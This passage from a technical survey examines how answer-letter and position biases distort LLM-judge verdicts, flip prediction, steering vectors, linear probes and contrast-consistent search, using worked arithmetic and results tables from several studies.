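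The mixture can precisely describe a preference that depends on the order of the options. In the example with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, suppose the model uses the first preference ordering on 90% of runs when $i$ is listed first and on 10% when it is listed second. The model then chooses $i$ on 86% of runs in one order and 14% in the other, for an average of 50%. Chawla and colleagues didn't let the shares depend on the order of the options, so it remains an open question whether that order affects which preference ordering a model uses.

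### Predicting a flip from one order

Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, asked whether a judge's activations in one order could be used to predict whether swapping the responses would change its verdict. Four small judges compared 534 pairs of responses from JudgeBench, writing brief reasoning and a confidence score before each verdict. The researchers trained a linear probe on the activation just before the verdict in the first order. They used the second order only to label whether the verdict flipped.

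The baseline for comparison with the probe used the judge's stated confidence, the gap between the verdict logits, the response lengths and the judge's first choice. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipping pair gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen non-flipping pair. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Judge | Verdicts that flip | Baseline | Probe | Probe, moved to MT-Bench |
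|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

Suppose that first place adds a constant $B$ to a response's log-odds, and that the judge's log-odds for the response shown first are $y$. After the swap, that response's log-odds are $y - 2B$, so the verdict flips exactly when $y$ lies between 0 and $2B$. The logit gap alone should then predict flips almost perfectly. The baseline using only that gap fell far short, which counts against one constant bias acting on fixed preferences. However, each judge wrote its reasoning before the verdict. That reasoning can differ between the orders and can push the final logits far apart even when the judge began with only a slight preference.

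The probe's success means the activations contain information about flips that the baseline lacks. That information could be about how close the two responses are in quality or how strongly position affects the particular comparison, and the judge may not use it. In the first order, the judges agreed with the reference answer on 47% to 51% of flipping pairs and on 60% to 69% of the others. Indifference would produce a rate near 50% on flipping pairs, but so would a fixed habit of choosing one position if the better response comes first about half the time.

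### Checks on a tied average

Before interpreting a flip, a researcher has to know how often the answer changes when the same prompt is repeated. Shaik and colleagues repeated 100 prompts in the same order and no verdict changed, while swapping the order changed 19 to 47 verdicts, depending on the judge. In *JEV versus LLMs* (2026), the model JEV chose the same winner on 98.6% of 493 repeated requests. Swapping the order changed 8.8% of its choices in one study and 8.5% in another. JEV favoured the second statement in the first study but had almost no average preference for either position in the other, so a single rule such as "choose the second" can't explain both results.

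Another check is to offer the same option twice. Any preference must then come from the letters or positions. Buchanan and Foster measure the result with a reflexivity index:

$$R = 1 - \frac{|p_A - p_B|}{p_A + p_B}$$

The index is 1 if both letters are equally likely and approaches 0 as the model favours one of them. In the running example, the bias of 1.5 gives "A" a probability of 0.818, so the index is 0.36. Under the separable model, half the log-odds gap between the two orders is also 1.5 for every other pair. If a model instead uses "A" as a sign of indifference, its lean towards "A" should be strongest for identical options and shrink when it has a clear preference. However, choosing between identical options is an odd task, and a model may treat it differently from a real tie.

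Other checks use the original pairs. The table compares what an indifferent model would do with what to expect when position overrides a real preference:

| Check | Indifference | A preference that position overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Compare flips with the strength of preference | flips cluster where the options are nearly equal in value | flips also occur where one option is clearly better |
| Offer "no preference" as an answer | the model uses it on the pairs that flipped | the model mostly keeps choosing an option |
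| Clearly improve one option | the model chooses that option in both orders | flips continue unless the improvement outweighs position |

The first check requires an estimate of preference strength that doesn't come from the flipping pair. That pair's two answers average near 50% whatever caused the flip, so flips would always seem to cluster at weak preferences. Fitting utilities to the other pairs avoids this circularity. If the model clearly ranks $x$ above several outcomes and all of those above $y$, a flip between $x$ and $y$ is unlikely to reflect indifference.

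Offering a "no preference" answer adds a third option with its own letter and position, so the researcher has to rotate it through the list too. A model may choose that answer out of caution, as the models that answered neutrally in nearly every dilemma may have done. A model could also have no preference because it overlooked a deadline. Only a question whose relevant content favours one option, such as the one about investments with a two-year horizon, can reveal that mistake.

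## Effects on concept directions, probes and steering vectors

Researchers often build concept directions from multiple-choice questions. They compare a model's activations on answers that fit the concept with its activations on answers that don't. If the two groups of answers also differ in their letters or positions, that difference becomes part of the direction.

### The letter inside a steering vector

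Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built steering vectors for seven behaviours. One of them is "myopic reward", a preference for small immediate rewards over larger later ones. A question of this kind, which Braun quotes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), offers (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. The researcher makes two copies of the question and ends one with "A" and the other with "B". The copy that ends with "B" shows the behaviour. The steering vector is the average difference between the activations at the final letter:

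$$s = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[a(x_i, y_i^+) - a(x_i, y_i^-)\big]$$

Here $x_i$ is a question, $y_i^+$ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour (the target answer), and $y_i^-$ is the other letter.

The two copies of the prompt differ only in the answer letter, and *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that this one token carries the entire contrast. Panickssery and colleagues argue that keeping the rest of the prompt constant cancels other influences, but it doesn't cancel the influence of the letter. When they plotted the activations along their main directions of variation, those for "A" and "B" always formed separate clusters, while the behaviour and its opposite separated only from about a third of the way through the layers.

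A simple model shows what this does to the steering vector. Let $v$ be the difference between the target answer and its opposite, and let $t$ be the difference between "A" and "B". In the usual layout, $t$ also includes the difference between first and second place. If the parts add up, the difference for question $i$ and the average over all questions are

$$v + l_i\,t \qquad\text{and}\qquad s = v + \bar{l}\,t$$

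where $l_i$ is +1 if the target answer is A and −1 if it is B, and $\bar{l}$ is the average of $l_i$. Take $v = (1, 0)$ and $t = (0, 3)$, so the letter has three times the effect of the behaviour. Cosine similarity measures whether two vectors point the same way: it is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

| Share of questions whose target answer is A | Steering vector | Cosine similarity with $v$ |
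|---|---|---|
| 100% | (1, 3) | 0.32 |
| 60% | (1, 0.6) | 0.86 |
| 50% | (1, 0) | 1.00 |

If the target answer is always A, the vector mostly represents the letter. Splitting the target answers equally between A and B cancels the letter in the average, but each difference is still (1, 3) or (1, −3), where the first number is the behaviour and the second is the letter. Two differences with opposite letters have a cosine similarity of −0.8, even though they contain the same behaviour. The researcher can cancel the letter within each question by presenting the options in both orders and averaging the two differences, as Yu and colleagues do in one of their experiments.

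Balancing the answer letters cancels the letter's effect in an average, but not in every method of extracting a direction. In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) made vectors against social bias from pairs of prompts that differ only in the answer letter. They took the first principal component of the differences rather than the average. This component is the direction along which the squared differences have the largest sum. Squares are never negative, so opposite letter differences add up instead of cancelling. In the example with balanced letters, each question adds 1 to the sum of squares along the behaviour direction and 9 along the letter direction, so the first component is the letter direction.

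How much this affected their own vectors depends on the relative size of the two signals in Mistral 7B, the model they used. The vectors produced an average gain of 12.8% on BBQ, the test that supplied the training questions. They also improved results on other tests, including StereoSet, which compares the probabilities of sentences and involves no letters, but the average gain there was only 1%.

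BBQ's questions are about people from different social groups, and half of them leave out the information needed to answer. In one example, the police stop a car with David Li and Timothy Schneider in it, and the question is who was driving. Steering changed the model's answer from "David Li" to "Can't answer". *Beyond Bias Scores* (2026) shows that the bias score on questions with missing information is multiplied by the rate at which the model gives an answer. A vector that only makes "Can't answer" more likely therefore lowers the score, even if the remaining answers are just as stereotyped.

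### Steering that works better for one letter

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) balanced the answer letters when extracting vectors, but still found that the letter affected the results. The researchers tested Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, adding each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they measured the log-odds of the target answer over the other one. They defined steerability as the slope of a straight line fitted to these values, so a negative slope means that adding more of the vector makes the target answer less likely.

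On many datasets, the slope depended on whether the target answer was A or B, which Tan and colleagues call "steerability bias". The direction of this bias varied between datasets. Steering worked better when the target answer was B on a dataset about accepting correction, and when it was A on one about self-awareness. Some datasets use statements that the model accepts or rejects, so the target answer can also be "Yes" or "No", and on these, steering tended to work better towards "Yes". The A/B and Yes/No differences often explained a large part of the variation between questions, but on many datasets most of it remained unexplained. Because an answer's letter and position change together in these prompts, either could be responsible for the A/B difference.

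The arithmetic is the same as for log-odds. Suppose one unit of steering raises the log-odds of the target answer by 0.5 and the log-odds of "A" over "B" by 1.5. The slope is then 2 when the target answer is A and −1 when it is B. The average over a balanced test is 0.5, so steering seems to work, although it lowers the log-odds of the target answer on half the questions. Tan and colleagues found a similar pattern. On several datasets, including the one about myopic reward, the slopes fell into two clusters, and on many of the least steerable datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

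Balancing can't rule this out, because it only removes the letter from the average training difference and doesn't control what later layers do with the resulting vector. The model has to turn a direction for short-sightedness into an "A" on some questions and a "B" on others, and it may do this better for one letter. For example, Lieberum and colleagues found components in Chinchilla that strongly raised one or two letters when those were correct but did little for the others.

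Tan and colleagues add that correcting the model's letter probabilities doesn't help either. This correction shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every steering strength, so the slope stays the same, as do attribution scores.

A test without letters gives better evidence that a vector contains the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues also had Llama 2 7B Chat answer open-ended questions, and GPT-4 rated the answers from 0 to 10. The results for the myopic-reward vector were:

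| Test | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the short-sighted letter | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Rating of open-ended answers | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |

Adding the vector made the open-ended answers more short-sighted but had almost no effect on the letter answers. A vector that represented only "A" or "B" probably wouldn't do this. The open-ended test doesn't always show an effect, though. With the refusal vector, the ratings only moved from 4.60 to 4.62.

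Later work confirms that steering is unreliable and suggests that the letter in the training prompts isn't the only cause. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of training prompt. According to Braun's thesis, four end with the answer token, as in the original method. The other three leave it out and use instructions or worked examples to encourage or discourage the behaviour, with the activations taken at the end of the prompt. All seven kinds performed about equally well. They worked on average but often had the opposite effect on individual questions, so leaving out the final letter didn't make steering reliable. All the test questions still required an answer token, so a letter effect in the later layers could remain.

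Braun and colleagues also found that steering works better when the training differences point in similar directions. In the example above, a strong letter signal cancels in the average, but it would still lower this agreement because it makes balanced differences point in nearly opposite directions. Low agreement can also mean that the behaviour has no single direction, which is Braun and colleagues' interpretation. Averaging each question over both orders before computing the agreement would help distinguish the two explanations.

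*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) still uses this method to extract its vectors and measures them with Tan and colleagues' slope. The two models in Tan and colleagues' study are several generations old, so the size of the letter effect in current models is uncertain.

### Subtracting "yes" and "no"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, faced the same problem without an answer key. Their method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction that represents truth. The researcher writes each question twice, once ending in "Yes" and once in "No", and trains a probe on the activations. Let $p^+$ be the probe's probability that the "Yes" version is true, and $p^-$ its probability that the "No" version is true. Training minimises

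$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

averaged over all questions. The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, since exactly one version is true. The second rules out the empty solution of giving both versions a probability of one half.

A probe could satisfy both terms perfectly by reading only the last word and giving every "Yes" version a probability of 1 and every "No" version 0. Burns and colleagues therefore normalise the activations first. They subtract the average activation of all "Yes" versions from the activation of each one, do the same for the "No" versions, and divide each group by its standard deviation.

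Ignoring the rescaling, the effect is easy to calculate. Let $u$ be the difference between "Yes" and "No", $v$ the difference between true and false, and $k_i$ +1 if "Yes" is the true answer to question $i$ and −1 if "No" is. The difference between the two versions is $u + k_i v$ before the subtraction. Afterwards it is

$$(u + k_i v) - (u + \bar{k}\,v) = (k_i - \bar{k})\,v$$

Subtracting $\bar{k}$ removes $u$ from every question, whereas balancing the letters in a steering vector removes it only from the average. The true answers must vary for this to work. If "Yes" is true half the time, each question keeps a difference of $v$ or $-v$, but if "Yes" is always true, $k_i$ equals $\bar{k}$ and nothing remains. The subtraction also assumes that $u$ is the same for every question. If "Yes" changes the activations more on some topics than on others, part of that effect remains.

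The same step would help with answer letters. Subtracting the average activation of the "A" examples from each "A" example, and doing the same for "B", would stop the first principal component in the earlier example from capturing the difference between the two letters.

Even after "Yes" and "No" are removed, a probe can find features other than truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that arbitrary features satisfy the same consistency conditions. A probe could track any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions money. It would give the "Yes" version a probability of 1 and the "No" version 0 when the question mentions money, and do the reverse otherwise. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and are never close to 0.5, so the training objective can't distinguish this probe from one that detects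 truth. Normalisation doesn't prevent this, because the pattern reverses between questions instead of staying the same across all the "Yes" versions or all the "No" versions.

Whether a trained probe behaves like this depends on which features are prominent in the activations. Farquhar and colleagues built settings in which probes predicted some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. To address this, *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) adds a clustering step before the normalisation. If the questions about money form their own cluster, that property is constant within the cluster, and subtracting the cluster's averages removes it. This works for properties prominent enough to form clusters, but truth may not be the most prominent feature that remains.

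### The answer that the model already prefers

Yu and colleagues propose that much of what remains in such directions is the model's own preference among the answers. They argue that researchers who probe or steer for correctness, safety or social bias are mostly reading and changing the model's answer probabilities. For listed options, Yu and colleagues measure these probabilities by averaging the letter logits over different orders. The same paper contains the proof, discussed earlier, that balanced averaging cancels position effects.

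In their main probing experiment, Yu and colleagues kept the concept label fixed and changed how it related to the model's preference. They trained one probe on pairs in which the model strongly preferred the correct answer, and another on pairs in which it strongly preferred a wrong one. Both probes learned to give the correct answer the higher score. The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-3-12B, all without chat training, and questions from ARC-Challenge (science), BBQ (social bias) and SafetyBench (safety).

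They then used both probes to choose answers to the same new questions. As a baseline, they chose the option whose words had the highest average log-probability. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, the probe from the first group beat the baseline and the probe from the second group did worse. The second probe had apparently learned to give high scores to answers that the model gave low probability, which worked on its training pairs but not elsewhere.

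In another experiment the probes had no correct answers to learn from. Yu and colleagues trained them only on pairs of wrong answers, with the one the model preferred as the positive example. The probes still selected correct answers more often than the baseline did:

| Model | ARC-Challenge, baseline | ARC-Challenge, probe | SafetyBench, baseline | SafetyBench, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.0% | 78.0% | 55.0% | 61.3% |
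| Qwen2.5-14B | 56.4% | 81.0% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 55.6% | 69.7% | 45.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.4% | 83.3% | 51.7% | 66.7% |

These probes read the activations at the end of a single answer placed after the question, with no list of options and no letters. Label and position bias therefore couldn't enter the activations directly, and averaging had reduced it in the preferences that Yu and colleagues used for training. A probe can thus be free of these biases, select the right answers most of the time, and still not have learned the difference between right and wrong. However, the baseline is weak because it scores each option without showing the others, whereas the training preferences come from prompts that list all the options.

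The effect was weaker when the models wrote out a solution first. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Yu and colleagues sampled 128 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and used each probe to pick one. The probe trained on problems where the correct answer was the most common picked a correct solution on 78.7% of 188 new problems, compared with 70.7% for the probe trained on problems where a wrong answer was the most common. The second probe's direction must have contained something other than how common an answer was, because the correct answers in its training data were the less common ones.

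The results are also consistent with the directions representing concepts. When a model gives most of its probability to a wrong answer, it may represent that answer as correct. The labels in the second group of training pairs would then contradict the model's representation of correctness, and a probe that had found this representation would reverse on them too. Similarly, some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so a probe trained on wrong answers could learn plausibility. Yu and colleagues show that the directions don't follow the answer key, but their experiments can't separate what a model is likely to answer from what it represents as correct. Separating them would require cases in which the two differ, such as when a prompt instructs the model to answer wrongly.

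### Steering towards the wrong answer

The steering experiments used only Gemma-3-4B. Yu and colleagues averaged the difference between correct and wrong answers over 100 BBQ questions and, separately, over 300 SafetyBench questions. They then added a small multiple of the resulting vector while the model processed new questions. The answer to which the model already assigned a higher probability gained more log-probability than the other, whether it was correct or wrong.

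The vector came only from questions on which the model preferred the correct answer, so "correct minus wrong" was always also "preferred minus not preferred". A target answer that is always A mixes a behaviour with a letter in the same way. Let $c$ and $w$ be the parts of the difference that represent correctness and the model's preference. Every training difference was $c + w$, so the average contained both. The reversal shows that $w$ had the larger effect on the new questions, but $c$ could still be nonzero.

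Balancing the questions could separate $c$ from $w$. The difference is $c - w$ on questions where the model prefers the wrong answer, so an equal mix of these and questions where it prefers the right answer averages to $c$. The preferences would also need to be about equally strong in the two groups, because Yu and colleagues found longer and more consistent differences where the model's preference was stronger. This may also partly explain why steering works better on datasets whose training differences are more consistent.

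Yu and colleagues computed a vector from each kind of question for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B, using 80 pairs per kind. In a two-dimensional projection the two vectors pointed in roughly opposite directions, as they would if $w$ were much larger than $c$. But the projection keeps only the two directions of greatest variation, so it could leave out a smaller component that both vectors share. Steering with the sum of the two vectors would test whether such a component exists and has any effect.

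The same confound can affect a direction for time. Without a deadline, the model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied nearly always chose the ten-year investment. A "long-term minus short-term" direction computed from its answers to such questions would therefore also be a "preferred minus not preferred" direction, and averaging over option orders would not separate the two. With a six-month deadline, the model always chose the short-term option. On those questions, the direction should still separate the options in the same way if it represents time, but should reverse if it represents preference.

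### Concepts that explain a judge's choices

Researchers can also look for the concepts behind a model's choices without access to its activations. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, did this for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which judged 27,734 pairs of responses. A separate embedding model turned each response into a vector. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each input using a few features from a larger set, on the difference between the two vectors in each pair. GPT-5.1, one of the judges, also wrote a description of each feature, and 18 of the 32 descriptions passed a check on new pairs. Only 4 passed when the researchers used principal components instead of the autoencoder.

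One feature separates responses that stress concrete structures and measurable processes from those that stress flexibility and uncertainty. All three judges tended to favour the concrete responses, while the human raters tended to favour the others.

Wedgwood and colleagues assigned the two responses to places A and B at random and used one verdict per judge for each pair. The judges leaned towards B: GPT-5.1 chose it 53.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2% and Gemini 3 Flash 52.1%. This lean can't create features in the autoencoder, which never sees a verdict. It can affect the estimates of how much each feature matters. For each feature, the researchers fitted

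$$\Pr(\text{B wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta D + \gamma x)$$

where $D$ is 1 if B has more of the feature and 0 if A does, and $x$ is the difference in length. The feature's effect is the average change in B's win rate when $D$ goes from 0 to 1.

The formula has no separate term for order, but the constant $\alpha$ absorbs a fixed lean towards B. What remains is a distortion of scale, because the effect is a difference between probabilities. Suppose a feature adds 0.2 to the log-odds of whichever response has more of it:

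| Lean towards B, in log-odds | B's win rate if A has the feature | B's win rate if B has the feature | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.0% | 55.0% | 10.0 points |
| 0.46 | 56.5% | 65.9% | 9.5 points |
| 4.7 | 98.9% | 99.3% | 0.4 points |

A lean of 0.46, which corresponds to Claude's 61.2%, hardly matters. A lean of 4.7, which *BayesJudge* estimated for Claude-Haiku-4.5, would make the judge's choices look unaffected by almost every concept. A constant lean can shrink an effect without changing its sign, so it doesn't explain why judges and humans disagree about concreteness.

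Leaning towards A on some pairs and B on others also shrinks the effect, even though the leans cancel out in the average. If a judge leans by 4.7 towards B on half the pairs and by 4.7 towards A on the rest, the effect is still only 0.4 points. Gemini's 52.1% therefore doesn't rule out a large distortion.

A concept can also determine whether order matters. Suppose a judge picks B whenever exactly one of the responses is a refusal. Its verdict on those pairs doesn't depend on which response refuses, so $\beta$ is zero and refusal appears irrelevant. The effect would still show up in the fitted model's lean towards B on pairs that differ in a given feature. Ignoring length, this lean is $\alpha + \beta/2$, and it would be far higher for refusal than for other features. Comparing the lean across features would show which ones make a judge sensitive to order, without collecting new verdicts.

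Another method that the paper compares trains a network on the verdicts and extracts features from it. The network scores each response separately and predicts that the one with the higher score wins, so it cannot represent a preference for second place. If the more formal response had usually come second, the network could have accounted for a bias towards B, the second response, only by giving formal responses higher scores. Formality would then have falsely appeared among the judge's preferences. Randomising the order prevents this on average, so position bias only adds noise to the training data. Judging each pair in both orders would also show which verdicts depend on order, but would require another 27,734 judgements per model.
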